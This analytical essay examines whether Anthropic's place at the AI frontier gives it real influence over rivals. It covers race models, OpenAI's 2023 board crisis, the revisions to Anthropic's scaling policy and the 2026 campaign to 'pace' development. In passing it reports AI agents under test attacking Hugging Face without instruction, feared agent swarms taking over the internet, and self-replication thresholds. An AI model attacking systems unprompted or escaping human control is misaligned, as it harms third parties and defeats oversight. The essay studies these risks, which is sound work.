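# Does staying at the frontier give a safety-focused AI lab real leverage as AGI nears?

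## The argument for staying at the frontier and the argument against it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A handful of companies are trying to build it, and some of their founders say they got involved partly because the technology worries them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest example. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it says reducing the risks of advanced AI is a main reason it exists, which makes it a *safety-focused lab*. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a similar purpose.

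The *frontier* is the most capable AI models at a given time, together with the few companies that build them. In late 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The usual argument for a safety-focused lab staying among them is that the position gives it *leverage*, meaning the ability to change what rivals or governments do, compared with what they would have done anyway. That comparison is hard to make. For example, if a lab publishes a safety method that its rivals would have invented a month later, the whole industry may adopt it even though the lab had almost no leverage.

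### The seat at the table

The "seat at the table" theory holds that only companies at the frontier get a hearing when decisions about advanced AI are made. It starts from the prediction that powerful AI will arrive whether or not any one company takes part, because enough others have the money and the desire to build it. If so, a careful developer can't choose a world without AGI, only whether to be among those who build it. The theory then holds that being at the frontier gives a lab revenue to pay for research, recruits who want to work on the best systems, early evidence of how new models misbehave, and the attention of politicians and the press. For the theory to succeed, these advantages have to change what other people do by enough to outweigh however much the lab speeds up development.

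Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, defended this view in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and says he is not a neutral party.) He argues that a competitive lab can make safety measures so cheap and practical that other companies adopt them. It can also report what powerful models do, which is useful even if no competitor follows. Karnofsky grants that non-profits look more neutral in policy debates, but says companies have an advantage when politicians want to know how a rule would affect business, as they often do.

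Anthropic calls the pressure that one lab's safety practices put on others the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes several ways this works. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once a lab has published them. Detailed public analyses of risk improve outside oversight. Responsible practices also attract talent, which rivals then have to compete for. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He says he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

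The recruitment story is the most specific of these, but it is one executive's recollection, with no rival or practice named. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely, likes the mechanism but worries that it may send a false signal, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite the practice that Anthropic likes to hear about, and the rival will overestimate how much recruits care. There is better evidence that rivals adopt published methods, but it is less clear that this adoption reflects leverage. Karnofsky points to reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers) and constitutional AI (training it against a written set of principles) as methods that began with safety in mind and spread through the industry. He also reports the standard rejoinder that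 they spread because they make products more useful. If so, rivals had their own reasons to adopt them.

Amodei concedes a good deal to the critics when he writes that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, because it can pull others up with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." A footnote adds that the mechanism still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz bases his objection on that footnote. If a lab can set an example from second place, or from a tie for first, then the extra influence of leading must by itself justify the extra acceleration. He thinks it doesn't, because he regards the "top" that Anthropic is pulling others towards as badly inadequate.

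Other founders have reasoned in similar ways. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes his answer as the starting point for a model of such races. Elon Musk has said that he started xAI because AI would arrive with or without him and he would rather take part than watch. Safe Superintelligence Inc., which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, instead announced that it would release no product before a safe superintelligence, giving up the customers and revenue that much of the seat-at-the-table argument depends on.

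### The case against

In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (Cold Takes, 2021), Karnofsky himself explained why people might find the argument too attractive. He distinguished two views of transformative AI. Under "caution", the worst outcomes come from building it in a rush, and the remedy is coordination and time. Under "competition", what matters is who gets there first. The two views lead to nearly opposite actions, such as holding back investment in AI labs or speeding up the lab with the wisest leaders. Karnofsky put serious weight on both but expected people to overrate competition, because they are too sure who the good guys are and because helping one side win is exciting and lucrative. He also noted that someone who cares mostly about caution may want haste now, to win a lead large enough to slow down later. Many safety-focused founders originally hoped for something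 close to this.

Other critics reject the bargain altogether, for different reasons. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligent AI for two decades, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances by limiting the scale of training and restricting some research. The agreement relies on verification because the parties don't trust one another. On this view, no company can make the race safe by joining it and behaving better than its rivals. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in 2023, wants governments to agree to pause the training of the most powerful systems. The pause would have to apply to careful labs as well as careless ones.

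Connor Leahy co-founded the AI company Conjecture and has worked with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. He argues that many people in and around the labs would stop AGI development in a saner world but avoid saying so publicly to keep their influence, and that the companies then cite this silence against anyone who does call for a stop. If he is right, the theory overlooks that people keep their influence by withholding the very statements that would make it worth having. Karnofsky's experience is slight evidence against this. He says that he constantly tells people he finds the situation terrifying and would favour a pause if everyone thought as he does, and that saying so seems to have had little effect.

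People have the same argument on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two online forums where much of the AI safety community debates, usually over whether someone worried about AI should work at Anthropic. Some critics there argue that early safety researchers at the labs, whatever they intended, sped up the technology and set no example that others followed. Joe Carlsmith (2025) gave perhaps the most careful reply in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and says that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He joined because he thought that working there, chiefly on the design of Claude's character, might be the best way for him to help. He also judged Anthropic to be good for the world on balance,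 partly because he thought the field would be worse without it. But he was less sure of this than he would have liked, and he wrote that his decision did not depend on it, so long as his own work there did good.

Some people say that safety work should aim at restraining the labs from outside. Carlsmith answers that a lab is well placed to take some of the most useful steps towards restraint, such as showing what good testing looks like, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation. His critics pointed out that employees who hold shares lose money if their lab decides to stop, and one commenter argued that people who assess a model's safety should not stand to lose large sums by finding it unsafe. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real but kept his equity for the time being. The conflict matters beyond his own career because the argument for staying at the frontier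 assumes that a lab's people will still want to use their influence for safety when doing so costs them money.

### Would progress slow if the lab stepped back?

Both sides agree that faster development has a downside, but they disagree about how much of the speed one lab is responsible for. Karnofsky thinks it is not much. He argues that if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous left the industry tomorrow, those who remained would take the investment and much of the talent, and progress would slow slightly. He rejects the ​comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody would like to slow down and nobody dares to go first, because in his view too many of the players simply want to race. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that this was less true around 2019 to 2021, when the field had only a few serious labs and their leaders were all fairly anxious about AGI. Karnofsky granted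 that an exit then would have caused a longer delay, though he thinks people would have done less with the extra time. An argument for Anthropic's presence in 2026 therefore does not automatically justify its founding in 2021.

This fits awkwardly with the race to the top. If rivals don't share the lab's worries, they will copy what helps them hire, sell or avoid embarrassment, and ignore what slows them down. Karnofsky more or less says this when he stresses measures that burden companies very little. The theory therefore predicts real influence over undemanding safeguards but weak influence over the pace of development, where critics most want it.

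Current scores support the claim that the leaders can replace one another. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its index with 58 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and Google's best model had 50. The next day, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 59, although only selected users could try it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Three weeks later, a Google model with 61 points ranked third, behind new releases from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

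A second index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale and allows a rough conversion of leads into time. The record rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. OpenAI and Google DeepMind held every record in that period until June, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead by 0.8 points. That lead equals about three weeks of progress and is well inside the margin of error. If Anthropic had vanished in the summer of 2026, the public frontier would therefore have moved back by weeks. Epoch AI puts the average lag of models with freely downloadable weights at four months in 2026.

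But these gaps measure only who could take Anthropic's place today, not how much competition from Anthropic has sped up OpenAI and Google. That speedup is the core of the acceleration objection, and close scores are what one would expect if the labs were pushing each other to move faster.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how that pressure could reduce safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

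When everyone can see everyone's capability, the best team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader can afford to be only as careful as its lead allows. With *µ* no greater than *e*, the overall chance of disaster is

1 − *µ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)).

When *µ* and *e* are both 1, the model gives a 75% chance of disaster with three teams and 80% with four. This illustrates the acceleration objection, since another entrant narrows the expected lead and makes the winner less cautious. But if the fourth team's arrival somehow halved the enmity among all the teams, the risk would fall to about 61%, lower than with three hostile teams. These figures come from a toy model and don't measure the real level of danger. Extra teams also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting.

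The model leaves out what Anthropic says it is doing. It treats safety only as a burden that each team bears alone, so no team can invent a less burdensome precaution and give it away. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer. It models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at will while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the more capable firm has run ahead of that knowledge. Faster safety progress widens the range of conditions in which the firms voluntarily hold back, which supports the case for a lab that produces safety research, but the model doesn't require that research to come from the frontier. Because only the leader's capability creates danger directly, a firm in second place adds to the danger only by pushing the leader to go faster, which fits Mowshowitz's argument fairly well.

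In their other paper, Fudenberg and Koh examine Karnofsky's worry about rivals who would never stop. When the danger is high relative to the profits, each firm wants to stop if the other does. But if the firms put too little trust in each other's good sense, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Whether the real industry looks like this is in dispute. AI Impacts, a research group, compares the labs to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates. It points out that people can act as if they are in a race when they aren't, since the excuse that others would otherwise win holds only if the prize is worth having.

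### A worked example

Whether a safety-focused lab reduces risk by staying at the frontier depends heavily on what would happen without it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the lab brings dangerous AI forward by 3 months, and each lost month of preparation adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The lab's presence then adds 1.5 points. Suppose also that its influence, if it works, would cut the risk by 10 points. Staying reduces the risk overall only if the chance of success is above 1.5 / 10, or 15%. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

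| Illustrative case | Cost (points) | Gain if influence works (points) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab brings AI forward by 3 months | 1.5 | 10 | above 15% |
| Rivals would have filled most of the gap, so it comes only half a month sooner | 0.25 | 10 | above 2.5% |
| 3 months sooner, but half of the safety gain would have happened anyway | 1.5 | 5 | above 30% |
| First place instead of second: 1 month sooner, 2 points more influence | 0.5 | 2 | above 25% |

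Defenders of Anthropic tend to argue from the second row and critics from the third. Either side can easily apply the counterfactual selectively, for example by saying that rivals would have built the models anyway while crediting the lab with every safety practice that later spread. The last row is Mowshowitz's case, and it can fail even where the first one passes. None of the rows accounts for influence that backfires, for instance by making the race look respectable, or for a lab that uses its position to shape rules in its own favour (the charge of regulatory capture).

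Nobody can measure these quantities directly, but we can narrow them down by looking at what labs did and what followed. For each episode, we can ask what the lab wanted, what it got that would not have happened anyway, and whether its frontier position was the reason or a good argument, a law, a scandal or a lab in second place would have had the same effect.

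## Whether a lab can hold itself back: OpenAI's board and Anthropic's scaling policy

A lab can't bargain with rivals unless it has the power to restrain itself, though it can publish a useful safety method without that power. An offer to slow down alongside rivals has little credibility if the lab's investors or staff would overrule it, and rivals who doubt the offer have good reason to keep racing. Restraint matters even more when rivals refuse to slow down, because a lab that will build whatever its rivals build has little left to threaten or promise. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to bind themselves in advance, OpenAI by putting a non-profit board in control of the company and Anthropic by publishing conditions under which it would stop.

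### OpenAI's founding promises

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. In its founding statement that December, which Nonprofit Quarterly quotes, OpenAI hoped for "a leading research institution" that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. In emails that OpenAI later published, Altman also proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

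In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient." It also made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

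OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, the details were left to case-by-case agreements, and no outsider could enforce the promise. Still, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as evidence that its structure gave it the right incentives. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. It also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement in that restructuring, according to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Then Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five new principles without the clause. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The new text doesn't expressly withdraw the promise, and Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. But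 he doesn't specify what would trigger that cooperation or commit OpenAI to stop competing.

### The board seat that came with a grant

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker led by Holden Karnofsky, tried to influence OpenAI from inside. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to help oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work the grant funded. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations working only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for serious study of future policy problems and for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

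Benjamin Ross Hoffman, however, argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that OpenAI mainly gained validation as a safety project from the exchange, since it had little need for the money. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The two organisations also had close personal ties. The grant page discloses that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

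Open Philanthropy said it would judge the partnership partly by whether it led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. Public evidence of this is thin. In early 2018 OpenAI listed four directors, so Karnofsky had one vote in four. A commenter on the EA Forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* wrote that Karnofsky made room for safety concerns and encouraged other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to establish what a board would have done without a particular member. The commenter also denied that the grant paid for the seat, saying Altman had offered the seat quite casually. If so, the money may have bought even less than it seemed to. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year and was one of the directors who later dismissed Altman.

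### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so because the non-profit controlled the company and no investor could outvote its board.

Altman was back within five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many of them had money at stake, since a planned share sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that investors led by Microsoft pushed for Altman's return and a new board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, had told Altman of the dismissal but then wrote that he deeply regretted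 his part in it.

The evidence that this was a fight between safety and profit is weak, though people often describe it that way. The directors did not point to a dangerous model. Toner's main complaint later was that Altman had not kept the board informed. For example, she said it learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety. The board was trying to replace its chief executive, so the crisis did not test whether it could halt a training run.

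An order to halt would probably have fared no better, though. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the staff stay, Microsoft keep supplying computers or investors put in more money. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." That might have been true if the technology had disappeared with the company, but most of the people who knew how to build it would have gone to Microsoft, which had no non-profit board above it.

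The board might have prevailed if it had explained itself better or won over senior staff beforehand. But OpenAI's success had strengthened the board's opponents. Proponents of the seat-at-the-table argument count revenue, talented staff and powerful partners as benefits of being at the frontier, but in November 2023 the board lost because of them, even though it was formally in charge.

### The safety team's computing power

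Some of OpenAI's safety researchers later decided that they had little influence there either. In July 2023 the company had created a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more.

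Even if OpenAI had fully honoured the promise, the share of its computing power involved would have shrunk quickly, because the promise covered a fixed amount, not 20% of whatever OpenAI acquired later. If OpenAI's total had grown 4.2-fold a year, roughly as fast as the computing power used to train leading models, that amount would have been about 5% of the total after one year and 1% after two.

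OpenAI's failures gave Anthropic recruits and a safeguard to advertise. Leike joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. Others who left revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after press reports, and Anthropic later promised in its policies not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

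### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

When Anthropic began, many supporters believed it would avoid pushing the capability frontier, and there is evidence for this. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 but held it back from public release, and in early 2023 it wrote that it didn't wish to speed up capabilities progress. The independent writer Gwern Branwen recalled that a 2022 conversation with Dario Amodei left the impression that Anthropic would study the strongest models privately but release only second-best ones.

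Nobody has produced a firm promise in writing, which is evidence that Anthropic never made one. By spring 2023 Anthropic was also telling investors something quite different from such a promise. In a leaked pitch, it described a planned model ten times as capable as the best then available, and predicted that companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for others to catch. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised scores above those of GPT-4. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic who pressed employees about this says many of them disputed that Anthropic had broken any such promise. By the critic's account, they said to hold the company to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) instead, because that was an explicit commitment.

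So some people probably did hear assurances, but these were too vague to restrain anyone. The RSP was supposed to fix that.

### How the scaling policy worked

Anthropic (2023) published the first RSP that September and modeled it on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards a model with those capabilities would need. Anthropic put Claude 2 at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

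Anthropic promised to test for the next level whenever "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to have the tests trigger with a sixfold safety margin, so a model that only just passed could grow fourfold before its next test and still be at about two-thirds of the danger point. If a test triggered before the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would pause training. It also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.

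A footnote in Anthropic's policy stated that other companies' dangerous models didn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. The policy made an exception for rivals only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would consult governments before using it. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

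Anthropic had more trouble following the details of its policy. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the added risk minimal. The new version lengthened the testing interval to six months and dropped the numerical margin.

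### Who copied whom?

Anthropic cites the RSP as a success for the race to the top. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after the RSP, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after the RSP. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft followed in early 2025, and xAI released a draft.

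The order of events fits other labs imitating Anthropic, but the idea came from outside Anthropic. When it announced the policy, Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, with "originating and spearheading" the approach. Governments were already asking for something similar. Before its AI summit in November 2023, Britain urged companies to adopt "responsible capability scaling" and asked them to publish their safety policies. OpenAI announced its preparedness team days before that summit. Google DeepMind's framework appeared days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks.

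Most likely, ARC Evals supplied the idea, Anthropic showed that a serious developer would adopt it, and governments then came to expect similar policies from other developers. Anthropic probably brought rivals' policies forward by some months and influenced their form, especially OpenAI's, which also tied development to risk thresholds. It is much less clear that rivals would have published nothing without Anthropic's example. Anthropic also did not need to be in first place to have this effect. The first RSP, the best example of the race to the top, came out when Claude 2 trailed GPT-4.

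### What happened to the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the first rewrite, kept the promise to stop by committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Smaller changes later loosened the policy. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic argued that these employees were too few to add much to the relevant risks.

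Under version 2.2 of its scaling policy, Anthropic could also lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework in April 2025.

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the unilateral promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." If a model could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic promises to delay it in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead, and the promise holds only until that lead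 is gone. The second is when every relevant competitor has strong safeguards and Anthropic needs time to match them.

| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Use equivalent interim measures; pause training of models at or above the dangerous level until security is adequate | May lower the required safeguards |
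| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay only with a clear lead, or to match rivals that are all careful | No promise to delay in a close race |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.0, but "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases | No promise to delay in a close race |

The table does not cover a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation Anthropic has most often warned about. With public models only weeks apart in 2026, Anthropic would also struggle to show the "clear evidence" of a lead that the first condition requires.

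Anthropic's main reason is that if a careful lab stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful lab loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet. It adds that tests rarely prove a model has crossed a threshold, that the US government has shown little interest in safety rules, and that one company may be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

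The critics are right about what Anthropic gave up, though the new policy does add regular public risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also read the old policy as a commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported the change as a dropped pledge and cited an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asked why any other lab should now make the commitment. The LessWrong post announcing the new version accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

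Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it followed its own procedure for doing so. But it revised the policy because of competition, which the first version had explicitly ruled out as a reason.

A conditional promise can be a better bargaining tool than an unconditional one. If Anthropic would stop regardless, rivals gain nothing by stopping too. An offer to match their safeguards gives them a reason to improve, but only if they can tell when the condition is met and believe that Anthropic will then act. Under the current policy, Anthropic itself judges whether the condition is met and whether to act, often with little information about what competitors are doing.

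### Who can overrule Anthropic's management?

Staying at the frontier has already changed which investors Anthropic will accept. In July 2025 *WIRED* published a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek money from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He disliked the decision but thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He hoped to give such investors a financial stake but no control, though he recognised that the prospect of future money could give them informal influence. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an Anthropic funding round that September.

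The main formal check on Anthropic is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the Trust to choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. The Trust can therefore help replace a chief executive, as OpenAI's directors briefly did. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent.

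The Trust has a narrower role in decisions about individual models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, normally decide whether the risks are acceptable. The board and the Trust must both approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. This gives the Trust a veto when competition is most likely to distort judgment. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps those powers. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy, so it could remove the veto even if the Trust objected.

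The Trust would also face the kind of pressure from investors and employees that defeated OpenAI's board. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power, and its employees could leave for rivals. A stock-market listing wouldn't by itself reduce the Trust's power, but it would add public shareholders who could sell if a delay hurt revenue. Employees could also see from the daily share price how much a pause was costing them.

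## Influence over rival labs: the 2026 campaign to slow AI development

By 2026 Anthropic's scaling policy no longer required it to stop while careless rivals kept going. That autumn, instead of stopping alone, Anthropic tried to persuade those rivals to slow down too.

The campaign began in July, when more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They did not ask any company to slow down.

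Dario Amodei signed the statement, but so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Senior people at rival labs therefore already shared much of Amodei's view two months before he asked their companies to act on it.

Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said Coxon was right and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the blogger Rod Trent (2026) lists these warnings as evidence that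 existential risk is Anthropic's marketing.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, days after Coxon resigned, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but he now believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

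His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company takes in *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with employee-like access who check its safety practices from inside. They examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this to need government support, because the law restricts cooperation between competitors.
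3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China's. The easiest would ban uses such as making biological weapons, and the hardest would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down. Evaluators could still make an agreement to slow down more credible by giving each company some way to know whether the others were keeping it. But in September no such agreement existed, and Anthropic did not promise to delay any of its own models.

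### Nine hours of agreement

Leading figures from three rival labs endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), responded first, saying "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed 90 minutes later that "we need to pace the frontier." That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

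Only Altman made a specific commitment, calling embedded evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and saying OpenAI would do the same. He added that OpenAI needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But none of the three agreed to a specific limit on training or research. Mark Zuckerberg kept Meta out altogether, saying each company should make sure its own technology was safe, as ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

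David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who objected that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for government. He wrote that failing to do so would expose the plan as a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop."

The labs had plenty of reasons to agree that weekend, regardless of what Amodei wrote. The midterm elections were about seven weeks away, data centres were unpopular, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

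OpenAI had also begun to move before the essay appeared. Days earlier, its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, had called for mandatory national safety requirements and international work on when development should "slow or stop", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). In the reply quoted by Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, Altman said pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". And on the day before Amodei published, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Amodei did not delay Anthropic's own share offering, as the commentator Dave Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

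The essay probably did not change many minds at OpenAI, but it gave the labs a concrete proposal to support, and Altman explicitly took up the part about evaluators. Being a serious competitor probably helped Anthropic. Campaigners had asked for slower development for years without getting such a response, and a lab risks less by agreeing to slow down when a rival offers to do the same.

It is less clear whether being ahead helped. A lab that is behind has an interest in slowing the leaders, so the same essay might have looked self-serving from Meta. But a leader can also benefit from a slowdown that preserves its lead, which is why Karpf (2026) stressed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while it proposed rules for everyone.

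### What happened to the evaluators

Anthropic acted on its promise within about a month. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit it had credited with the idea behind its scaling policy. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

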